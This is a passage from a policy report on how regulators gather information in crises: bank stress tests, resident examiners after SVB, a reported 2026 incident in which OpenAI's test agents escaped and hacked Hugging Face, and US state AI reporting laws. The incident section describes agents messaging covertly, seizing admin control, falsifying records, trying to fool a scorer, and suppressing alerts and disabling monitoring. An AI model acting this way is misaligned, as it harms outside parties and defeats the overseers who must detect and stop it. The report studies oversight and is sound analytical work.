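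The estimates were still uncertain because records of past borrowers could not show how people would behave during a shutdown, and because the analysis left out government payments to households, which turned out to be very large. The published figures were only totals and ranges, so outsiders could not tell which companies came closest to their minimum capital.

### The scenario that nobody asked about

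A stress test estimates the damage from one hypothetical event, and SVB was hurt by a different one, a rise in interest rates. The Federal Reserve's harshest scenarios for 2022 and 2023 were deep recessions in which short-term rates fell close to zero. Long-term bonds usually gain value when rates fall, so a bank with SVB's bonds could have looked healthier in such a test than it was. SVB had also grown too recently to have taken the Federal Reserve's test, and would have first taken it in 2024.

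The focus on unpaid debts goes back to 2009. Officials then valued most loans at what borrowers owed, without marking them down for changes in market prices, and mainly checked securities whose issuers might not pay. That was sensible in a mortgage crisis, but the same method would have found little wrong with SVB's government-backed bonds, which were unlikely to default but were losing value because interest rates had risen.

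A stress test with higher interest rates would have exposed SVB's losses, but not how quickly its customers would withdraw their deposits. Stress tests estimate a company's capital after two years or more, and SVB ran out of cash in two days. In 2024 the Federal Reserve ran a separate analysis in which deposits suddenly became more expensive, including one version with rising rates. It published only the banks' combined results and did not use them to set capital requirements.

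Recent changes have mostly concerned how the tests affect capital. In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each company's results over two years, so that its capital requirement would change less from year to year. The proposal would also cut some of the data that companies submit. Cutting unread reports saves money, but data that no stress test model uses might still help officials during a run, and they can't easily recreate years of it over a weekend.

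In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its stress-test models and scenarios for comment before using them. That would address the complaint that companies made to GAO about the 2009 test. In February 2026 it kept the existing stress-test capital requirements until 2027 so that it could consider the comments first. Critics of greater disclosure worry that companies will choose assets that do well in the published model. If they do, their capital will look safer in the results, and officials will learn less about the risks that the model leaves out.

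## Resident examiners

Reports and stress tests cover only what officials thought to ask in advance, while an examiner can ask new questions. At the largest American banks, some examiners work all year from an office inside the bank. If years of supervision help officials decide quickly, the benefit should be clearest at these banks.

### How examiners came to stay

The OCC ended surprise examinations of national banks in 1977 and built its first system for monitoring banks remotely. It relied more on remote monitoring in the 1980s, when examiners carried a 28-pound portable computer to store and share data. The Carter and Reagan administrations restricted hiring, and the number of examiners fell by 20 percent while the number of troubled banks rose. Bank failures followed. According to the OCC's *Evolution of Bank Supervision*, they showed the agency that remote monitoring could help on-site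 examiners but not replace them. By the end of the decade, the OCC had placed examiners inside the 11 largest banks.

Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank that the government rescued in 1984, was probably one of several reasons for the change. The OCC had rated the bank's condition "good" and its management "excellent" in early 1982, six months before the failure of a small Oklahoma bank exposed serious weaknesses in Continental's lending. By May 1984 depositors were withdrawing billions of dollars a week. The timing fits, and the case shows how badly periodic examinations could mislead. However, the OCC's history of the decade does not mention Continental. It attributes the placements to the general wave of failures and the danger that the biggest banks posed to the system.

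American Banker dates the resident programme to the 1990s, perhaps because the OCC formally set up its large-bank programme in 1995. According to Banking Exchange, the purpose was to let examiners watch a bank's daily work. The Federal Reserve adopted the idea later. GAO's *Risk-Focused Bank Examinations* (2000) found that the Fed still did much of its work off site and had no continuous presence at large banks. By 2014 the Fed had 15 to 20 staff working exclusively on each of the eight largest banking companies.

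### A year at one bank

A team starts the year with a plan. GAO found that the plans at seven large banks listed the areas examiners would review and in what order, based on each bank's business and structure. The team updates its assessment of the bank's risks every quarter. In between, examiners read the reports that managers write for their own use, study the work of the bank's auditors, and meet its senior staff. At one bank, examiners noticed a large trading loss in the internal data and decided to examine the trading business more closely. At another, they learned in conversation that the bank planned to buy an investment firm, so they scheduled a review of how it would manage the new business.

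The team also carries out targeted examinations of single activities, such as energy lending, and usually reports the results in a letter to managers. An annual report sums up the year but may leave out problems the bank has already fixed, so an official who reads only that report will know less than the team.

Examiners cannot check everything. They used to go through a large share of a bank's loan files to establish what the loans were worth. Now they mainly test whether the bank's own controls work, and read enough files to judge that. In one case that GAO reviewed, examiners sampled 59 percent of a bank's commercial loans but did not single out commercial property loans. They gave three reasons:

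- The previous year's sample had shown no major disagreement between the examiners' ratings of property loans and the bank's.
- The bank's managers were quick to downgrade weak loans.
- The bank's auditors had reviewed 61 percent of its property loans and found no general weakness.

These are sensible reasons, but the last two depend on the bank's own judgement. GAO warned that a bank's risk systems could influence examiners too much. In a crisis, examiners may then share the bank's errors, as happened with Signature's liquidity reports.

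Federal law lets examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. This matters because some risks never appear in a report. For example, banks must hold capital against credit lines they have formally promised to customers. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who sat on the Federal Reserve Board after the 2008 crisis, says he has heard that some banks now offer "uncommitted" lines while privately assuring customers that they will honour them. Banks do not formally report these lines, so regulators need somebody inside the bank to notice them. Customers would probably draw on them in a panic, and an official relying on reports would underestimate how much cash the bank needed.

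### Too slow to begin during a run

Hsu wrote in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that an examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks. They request and interpret information, ask for more, and document their conclusions. California closed SVB two days after the bank announced its losses. Nobody could have started and finished an examination in that time, so officials had to rely on what they had learned from earlier work and what they could learn by calling people they already knew.

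Supervisors may not need an office inside the bank to gain that knowledge. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, assigns supervisors to large banks but does not usually station them there. They meet managers regularly and can make a firm pay for a report by an independent expert. Firms must also tell the regulator anything it would reasonably expect to know.

The British authorities also faced an emergency in March 2023, because SVB had a subsidiary in London. On Friday, March 10, the Bank of England said it intended to put the subsidiary into an insolvency procedure and that the subsidiary performed no critical functions for the financial system. By Monday morning the Bank had instead sold it to HSBC for one pound, and all the subsidiary's depositors kept their money. The speed suggests that officials do not need resident examiners to act over a weekend.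 However, the subsidiary was small, and the change of plan suggests that officials had not settled beforehand what its failure would mean.

### How long the information lasts

In a 1998 study, the economists Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther compared examiners' ratings with a statistical model that predicted bank failures from public accounts. If examiners had not visited a bank for more than two quarters, the model usually predicted better than the rating whether the bank would survive.

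Beverly Hirtle and Jose Lopez found in 1999 that an old rating adds information to the public figures for between a year and a half and three years on average, and for less time at banks already in trouble. The two results are compatible, because an old rating may predict failure less well than new accounts and still contain information that the accounts leave out.

Allen Berger, Sally Davies and Mark Flannery found in 2000 that supervisors of large banking companies were less accurate than share and bond markets at predicting changes in performance, although supervisors may have done better soon after an inspection. Supervisors and bond rating agencies each had some information that was useful to the other.

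These studies are a poor guide to a run, because they mostly measure problems that grow over months. But they probably understate what examiners contribute. In 2003 Gunther and Robert Moore found that examinations led banks to correct losses they had under-reported. Public accounts are therefore partly the examiners' work, and a model that uses those accounts benefits from examinations even when it outperforms the ratings.

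Closer attention also seems to make banks safer. Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser noticed that supervisors spend extra time on the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, so a bank near the top of its district gets more attention than a similar bank in a district with many larger banks. In their 2020 study, the banks that received more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

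John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied a sudden loss of examiners. In 1983 a federal supervisor of savings and loan associations moved a district office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its staff did not follow. Savings and loans in that district then took more risk than those elsewhere. The case is useful because the shortage resulted from an office move and was not simply a response to the condition of local lenders.

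Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner reported in 2025 that supervisors anticipate most bank failures. They also found that stricter supervision during the 2008 crisis made troubled banks recognise more losses, pay smaller dividends and close sooner, but also reduced lending. In separate work they showed that simple measures from public accounts have predicted failures well since the 1860s. Examiners may therefore add more by making weak banks admit their losses than by discovering which banks are weak.

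All this research concerns the condition of individual banks. It does not measure how well officials judge the harm one bank's failure would do to others, which is the harder part of a systemic-risk determination. GAO warned of the same weakness in 2000, saying that examinations organised around single institutions might miss risks across the industry.

### Capture, delay and secrecy

Critics of residence worry about capture, in which supervisors come to serve the interests of the firms they oversee. An examiner who spends years among the same bankers may adopt their view of the business or hope for a job at their bank. A team of foreign supervisors who reviewed the OCC's work recommended taking its resident examiners out of the biggest banks, according to American Banker. The examiners could then work together in a shared office and compare what different banks did. American Banker also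 reported that the OCC chose a compromise in 2014. It would have fewer resident examiners and would move the rest to another bank every five years.

Rotation is a drawback in an emergency, when officials need people who know a particular bank's habits and staff. An examiner in the first months at a new bank is still learning both. The shared office might have been more useful for a systemic-risk determination, since officials in March 2023 had to work out quickly which banks resembled SVB.

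Tarullo finds the usual account of capture unconvincing as a general explanation. He thinks banks would rather hire rigorous examiners than compliant ones, and he cites research suggesting that banks hire supervisors mainly for their expertise when rules become more demanding. The economist Edward Kane argued that officials delayed closing insolvent savings and loans in the 1980s to protect their reputations. Tarullo doubts that this fully explains supervision today, because supervisors now also have a reason to be tough, since an inspector general's review may blame them for a costly failure.

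Yet examiners still hesitate to act on the problems they find. The OCC's examiners first found unsafe practices at the Bank of New England in 1985. The bank kept growing quickly through acquisitions and commercial property lending, and failed in 1991. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) concluded that the OCC's oversight "was not timely or forceful". Supervisors of SVB and Signature were also slow to act on weaknesses they had identified.

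Tarullo attributes the delay partly to politics. In good times few people want banks to lend less. When the agencies proposed guidance in January 2006 on the risks of commercial property lending, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans.

The other part of Tarullo's explanation is that an examiner who pushes for action and loses the argument may lose standing with colleagues, and with the bank if it finds out. Over the years he has asked many supervisors why the prospect of a damning report does not outweigh this. They generally told him that a failure was unlikely and far off, while the consequences of displeasing their superiors were immediate. He admits that his survey was unscientific, but the answers are plausible.

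Even leaders who want strict supervision can make the problem worse by sending examiners a list of priorities. An examiner who works through the list is safe from criticism but takes a risk by spending time on anything else, so nobody may look at a danger that the leaders did not foresee. Examiners may also press a bank hard over a trivial fault because it is on the list. Bankers who complain of petty demands and critics who complain of laxity can therefore both be right about the same team.

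Secrecy makes these failings hard to correct. A bank that thinks an examiner has gone too far can complain to the agency or to a friendly member of Congress. If the examiner has missed something, the public usually finds out only after the bank fails. Publishing more supervisory findings would help a little, but it could not reveal what examiners had overlooked. Tarullo also expects that examiners would put less in writing if more were published.

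Tarullo accepts that one can learn little from reviews of failed banks about the banks that supervisors may have saved. But he doubts that this excuses supervisors' record, because three of the country's 25 or so largest banks failed within weeks of one another in 2023. He concludes that serious lapses will recur even under leaders who believe in supervision.

Tarullo sees some promise in how the Federal Reserve supervises the eight largest banking companies. Its committees for these companies bring examiners together with economists and market specialists, so a junior examiner can raise a worry informally before anyone has to defend it. Extending this to thousands of banks would take far more experts than the agencies have. Tarullo therefore suggests having an AI model search supervisory data for warning signs and requiring examiners to record what they did about each one. The record might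 help with the delays, although a model trained on banks' own figures could repeat the errors in those figures.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Banking agency leaders have since narrowed what examiners look for. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to define an unsafe or unsound practice mainly by whether it was likely to materially harm a bank's financial condition. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has taken the same approach and wants examiners to spend less time on processes and documentation. In November the Federal Reserve changed its ratings so that a large banking company can count as well managed even if its governance and controls are deficient, provided its capital and liquidity are satisfactory.

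The reformers' best argument is SVB's record. Tarullo himself observes that the bank's supervisors seem to have focused almost entirely on how it managed its liquidity and paid little attention to how much it had. Examiners who tracked the amount more closely might give officials better figures in a crisis. Tarullo also agrees that supervisors sometimes impose needless procedures on banks.

But some processes, such as a bank's plan for emergency borrowing, matter most on the night of a run. Neither SVB nor Signature could raise enough cash when it had to. Tarullo calls the new focus "badly misguided" because a bank with good ratios today can be taking risks that the ratios do not capture. Outsiders also cannot tell which processes examiners have stopped checking, and the effects of stopping may stay hidden until the next shock.

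In April 2026 the Federal Reserve also began requiring examiners to get specific approval for a horizontal review, which compares the same risk across several banks. Tarullo thinks some limits were reasonable, because examiners could use these reviews to press every bank into the same procedures. But the change directly affects systemic-risk findings, because an official who has to decide over a weekend whether other banks share a failed bank's weakness needs this kind of comparison. Filed reports can supply some of it, but not the judgement of people who have examined the banks side by side.

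In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the President. Tarullo expects the reasoning to apply to the FDIC, but a decision issued the same day probably exempts the Federal Reserve. He fears that officials whom the President can dismiss will favour easy lending. The ruling could also weaken a safeguard in the systemic risk exception, because the FDIC's two-thirds vote is a less independent check on the Treasury Secretary if the President can replace the people who cast it.

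The staff cuts may have the longest-lasting effect. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Federal Reserve would reduce its supervision staff by 30 percent, and the OCC has also cut jobs. The Federal Reserve had about 3,700 supervisory staff in 2022, up from 2,448 in 2001. A 30 percent cut would return it to roughly its 2001 level, when the banking industry was much smaller. The five largest banking companies had combined assets of $2.3 trillion in 1999 and $13.2 trillion in 2024.

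Fewer examiners could still be enough if they dropped work that nobody used. But the evidence from Little Rock suggests caution, and the agencies have already lost many experienced people to the cuts. A later administration could reverse a ratings rule within months but would need years to replace experienced examiners.

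## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using software tools. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and some of them got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to try to pass the test. OpenAI had no resident examiners at the time. One of the researchers who later investigated the attack called it "a major warning shot" in a personal piece for Planned Obsolescence. The harm was limited, but this is the closest thing so far to an AI emergency, and enough dates are public to work out roughly who knew what and when.

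### Warnings inside OpenAI

The first signs appeared in May, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. Agents in training had begun leaving messages for one another in a system meant only to deliver software to them. Around May 26, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access.

On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cyber test and found that agents were using the message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on July 5, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the software system. Staff took the system offline the same day, rebuilt it and restarted the cyber tests on July 7. Agents were back on the public internet on July 8.

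The leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board at the time. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

This resembles what happened at SVB, where supervisors found the weaknesses but did not press hard enough. An outside examiner who heard about the June 27 alert would have had good reason to ask why the test was still running. It is less certain that the examiner would have insisted on an answer, given the record of bank supervisors.

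### Nine days to find the source

The main attack lasted from Saturday, July 11, to Monday, July 13. Hugging Face detected it early that week and announced it on Thursday, July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system, but the company could not identify the model behind it and was still checking whether the agents had reached any customer's data.

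On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a worried customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert on Sunday, July 19. This time agents were gaining control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and responders began stopping the tests that evening. They still saw no connection with Hugging Face. On July 20 they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. It had also found the address of an OpenAI system during its own investigation. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and announced this on July 21.

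OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to recognise its own agents, and it did so by exchanging information with Hugging Face. It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the OpenAI address. If it noticed by July 16, an official with its evidence and the right to question AI developers might have made the connection several days sooner.

### When governments learned

Hugging Face said in its July 16 announcement that it had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not name an agency or give a date. Some officials therefore probably knew by then that an AI system had attacked a company, although nobody could have told them whose system it was.

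The dates for OpenAI's own contacts are vaguer. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* quotes an unnamed person who claimed that OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach. A company spokesperson confirmed talking to law enforcement and other authorities but gave no date. On July 23 a White House official told Reuters that somebody had briefed Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. The official did not specify who had briefed him or on which day. The FBI declined to comment, as Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

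The White House therefore knew of OpenAI's role within three days of the company's discovery, and perhaps within hours. OpenAI's list of key events gives the time of many of the agents' actions to the minute but has no entry for notifying a government. That omission is understandable in a technical list, but it leaves a gap in the public record. For SVB, by contrast, GAO established that the Federal Reserve had warned the FDIC on Thursday evening.

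Most of the delay came before OpenAI understood what had happened. A legal deadline that started with that discovery would have saved at most three days, while one that started with the June 27 alert could have involved officials two weeks before the attack.

### Six days with the records

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. The investigators planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They went back twice because the records were incomplete, and each time they revised their findings substantially.

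OpenAI gave the three investigators about 1.2 million entries from the message board, along with transcripts of agents at work that included the agents' written reasoning. The investigators had about 285 transcripts on their first two visits and about 1,300 by the last. Many transcripts were millions of words long. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, and took no payment.

The three investigators could not read all this in six days, so they used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They estimate that the work used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators often had to accept the agents' descriptions of the records without checking them. The investigators caught some of the mistakes only after a while and expect that others remain. About 5 percent of the agents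 in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

They left several other matters open:

- **Missing activity.** They estimate that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. Some agents also communicated elsewhere.
- **Altered records.** At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not exclude subtler ones.
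- **Worse behaviour.** OpenAI's terms left out whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, and how the behaviour arose in training.
- **OpenAI's own conduct.** The terms also excluded the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of its response.

The last exclusion matters most for working out who knew what. OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records dated from July 7 or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as only July 7 to 13. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. The dates of the alerts and of the July 20 discovery therefore come mainly from OpenAI, although Hugging Face took part in the July 20 exchange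 and could presumably contradict a false account of it. OpenAI also had the security firm CrowdStrike check its main findings.

The investigators could not query the research model that had driven most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. AI companies have since promised to let some outside assessors stay longer.

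This was quick by the standards of bank supervision, where an ordinary examination takes at least six weeks. But the terms were not agreed until July 29, and the findings appeared four weeks later. A government that had to decide over a weekend would have had, at best, something like the results of the first visit.

Hugging Face also used AI to read its records of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, and finished in hours what would normally take days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safety filters could not tell a defender studying an attack from somebody planning one, so it switched to an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Officials who plan to use commercial models in an emergency could face the same refusals.

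### What a minister would have lacked on day three

Suppose a minister had to decide on Monday, July 13, the third day of the attack, whether to declare an emergency.

| Question | When an answer became available |
|---|---|
| Is an AI system attacking a company? | Early that week to Hugging Face, July 16 to the public |
| Who is running it? | July 20 to the two companies, July 21 to the public |
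| Will the developer release this model soon? | July 28, when OpenAI explained that it was a research prototype never meant for release |
| Can anybody switch it off? | OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19 and reported the related models shut down by July 23, then found another version and shut it down on July 29 |
| How many agents are involved? | August 26: about 1,200 on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack |
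| What do they want? | A first explanation on July 21, a different one on August 26 |
| Who else has been affected? | Accounts on four other services, disclosed by July 28 |

The operator's identity would have been the most useful of these facts. Without it, a minister could not have told a foreign government's attack from a crime or a test that had gone wrong, and each calls for a different response. In this case the best response was probably to phone OpenAI and ask it to stop its tests.

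The scale of the harm was also unclear. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cites Hugging Face's later finding that the agents had reached only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests. A minister who declared an emergency on July 13 would have responded to a danger that looked greater than it was, but doing nothing would have left OpenAI's tests running for six more days, during which agents went on to break into OpenAI's own systems. The attack on Hugging Face was already fading, partly because many of the agents' test runs had ended by the morning of July 12, but no official could have known that either.

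The explanation of the agents' motives changed as people studied the records. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) thought the agents had wanted to copy test solutions from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents had impossible tasks and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In the transcripts, agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined it anyway, so the transcripts do not support Fortune's (2026) suggestion in late July that the models might not have considered their work cheating.

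A model that misunderstands its instructions needs a different remedy from one that ignores them. In its August 26 report, OpenAI called the agents' behaviour misaligned and traced it to impossible tasks, the models' persistence and the messages they sent one another. On September 25 the company acknowledged that it had at first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*. So about five weeks passed between the discovery on July 20 and the August report, which gave the explanation that would best help an official judge whether the same thing could happen again.

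### Delays in other cases

Other incidents in 2026 took longer to reach governments, or have left so few public dates that nobody outside can measure the delay.

| Event | Developer aware | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, July 11–13 | July 20 | Attack by July 16, OpenAI's role by July 23 | Attack on July 16, OpenAI's role on July 21 |
| Access to the Australian Medicare portal, June 18 | Unknown | September 10, after 84 days | Unknown |
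| Breaches of three organisations in Anthropic's tests, from April | Unknown | Unknown | July 30 |
| Breaches in Google's tests, dates unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Probing of US government sites, summer | Unknown | Unknown | By September 25 |

An AI agent got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18, and the Australian government learned of this on September 10. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California later alleged in court that OpenAI's models had obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. This is probably the same episode.

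The 84 days are hard to interpret without knowing when OpenAI found out. The company has been reviewing its models' past activity and notifying affected organisations during the review. If the review found the Medicare access in early September, OpenAI may have told the government promptly, and the failure was that nobody noticed for eleven weeks. If somebody at OpenAI had known since June, the company delayed reporting it. Better monitoring would help in the first case and a reporting deadline in the second.

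The date for Anthropic comes from a July 2026 Anadolu Agency report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The earliest incident was in April, so the public learned of it about three months later.

The US government sites are an unusual case because the government was itself the target. The Associated Press, reporting on OpenAI's pause in training in September, placed the activity in the summer. According to MeriTalk, newspapers named the Commerce and Education departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission as affected. OpenAI generally withholds the names of affected organisations to protect them, and had notified dozens by September 25. Each agency might have noticed something in its own records, but none would have seen the pattern unless the agencies compared records. Regulators had the same difficulty with LTCM in 1998.

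Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, argues that developers largely decide how to disclose incidents and what information reaches officials. The table mostly supports this claim. The attack became public quickly because Hugging Face noticed it and chose to announce it. OpenAI then had little to gain from silence, so its prompt admission is weak evidence of how a developer would behave if nobody else had noticed an attack.

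### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued the company on November 16. He alleges that it broke the state's unfair competition law and created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. No court has yet tested the claims.

The complaint's most relevant allegation, according to IBTimes UK, is that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, while telling investigators about more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks, and some of the difference might come from OpenAI's unfinished review or from how it defines an incident. But if the figures are right, officials with legal power to ask learned of about three times as many incidents as the public had. They learned this too late to help with an emergency in July.

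According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping before the attack. OpenAI's technical report already describes many of these signs, so the dispute will probably be about whether the company acted reasonably on them.

The state also says that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its work. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta pointed to OpenAI's October disclosure that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If that could also happen during an attack, a government relying on the developer's own alerts might receive no warning. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem every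 major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The complaint also alleges an escape on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. The complaint says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. If that is accurate, OpenAI noticed this escape far sooner than it had in July, and most of the remaining delay came from waiting for someone to act.

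## Reporting laws for frontier AI developers

California already had a reporting law for AI developers when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency agency, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union has a broader system, and the US federal government relies on voluntary agreements.

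### What California requires

After vetoing SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier AI, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts what should replace it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In September 2025 he signed the resulting law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Several duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

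The law centres on catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

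Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit this risk, and summarize their assessments when they release a new model. Any official can read these documents, but developers may black out trade secrets and security details. They must keep the unredacted text for five years, though SB 53 gives no agency an express right to ask for it.

Other information goes in confidence to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which normally deals with disasters such as wildfires, through an online portal linked from its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Every three months, large developers send a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, the use of their models inside the company. These summaries are the nearest equivalent to a bank's regular reports, but a developer may choose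 another "reasonable schedule", and the law doesn't require specific figures. Officials can compare banks that file the FR 2052a because they all fill in the same tables, whereas two developers' summaries might have almost nothing in common.

All frontier developers, large or not, must also report critical safety incidents. There are four kinds:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
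- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A developer has 15 days to report after discovering an incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which can be a police force.

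Only the deception clause can give officials a warning before anybody suffers harm. Snow's reading of the law seems right given what was public on August 10, since the attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. Outside investigators later found false entries in the agents' records. These are arguably deception, but the developer would be the first to decide whether they showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

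On August 22, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation and to strengthen the law's cybersecurity rules (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*). These changes might produce earlier warnings, but SB 53 already covers incidents involving unreleased models, and its reporting form must ask whether an incident came from internal use. The main obstacle in July was the definition of an incident, which earlier monitoring would not change.

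Cal OES must review developers' incident reports and may review reports from the public, so Hugging Face could have filed one. SB 53 does not authorize Cal OES to question a developer, demand its records or enter its offices. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

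California's law also protects employees who handle these risks if they warn the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. An employee could therefore lawfully tell federal authorities about an incident before the company did.

The attorney general or Cal OES may pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the federal government after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The clause allowing this does not mention the summaries of internal-use risk, which Cal OES may show only to staff who need to know. It is therefore unclear whether the White House could get these summaries, the most useful background documents, from California even in an emergency.

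### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same definitions as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), notes a marked difference from California in the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. The deadline for imminent danger is 24 hours, as in California.

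Reports will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the agency that closed Signature Bank. The RAISE Act does not let the office set an urgent deadline for an AI developer or close its business, as the department did with Signature. The office's staff may be able to learn from colleagues who handled the closure, but those colleagues knew the bank from examining it, and the act does not provide for similar examinations of AI developers.

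The act provides a form of standing access by requiring each large developer to file a statement naming three people who will receive questions from the office or other government bodies. It sets no deadline for their answers. But the office can write further rules, and lawmakers specifically mentioned information after an incident, so it could probably require follow-up reports. A company that operates without a current statement risks a fine of $1,000 a day, a trivial sum for a business with revenue above $500 million a year.

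New York's office may share both incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use of models with other government bodies. This makes New York a more useful source for federal officials than California, although New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines and the three contacts. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, and both may pass incident reports to the federal government. As in California, this permission does not cover the internal-use summaries.

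From January 1, 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the company can require them to do so on its premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor's report assesses the company's internal controls and explains any serious departures from the rules. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

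These audits could help officials judge whether to trust what a developer tells them in an emergency. But they will be up to a year old, and they test compliance with the section on frameworks and published reports. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor could complete the required work without checking whether the company had missed a 72-hour deadline.

### The European Union

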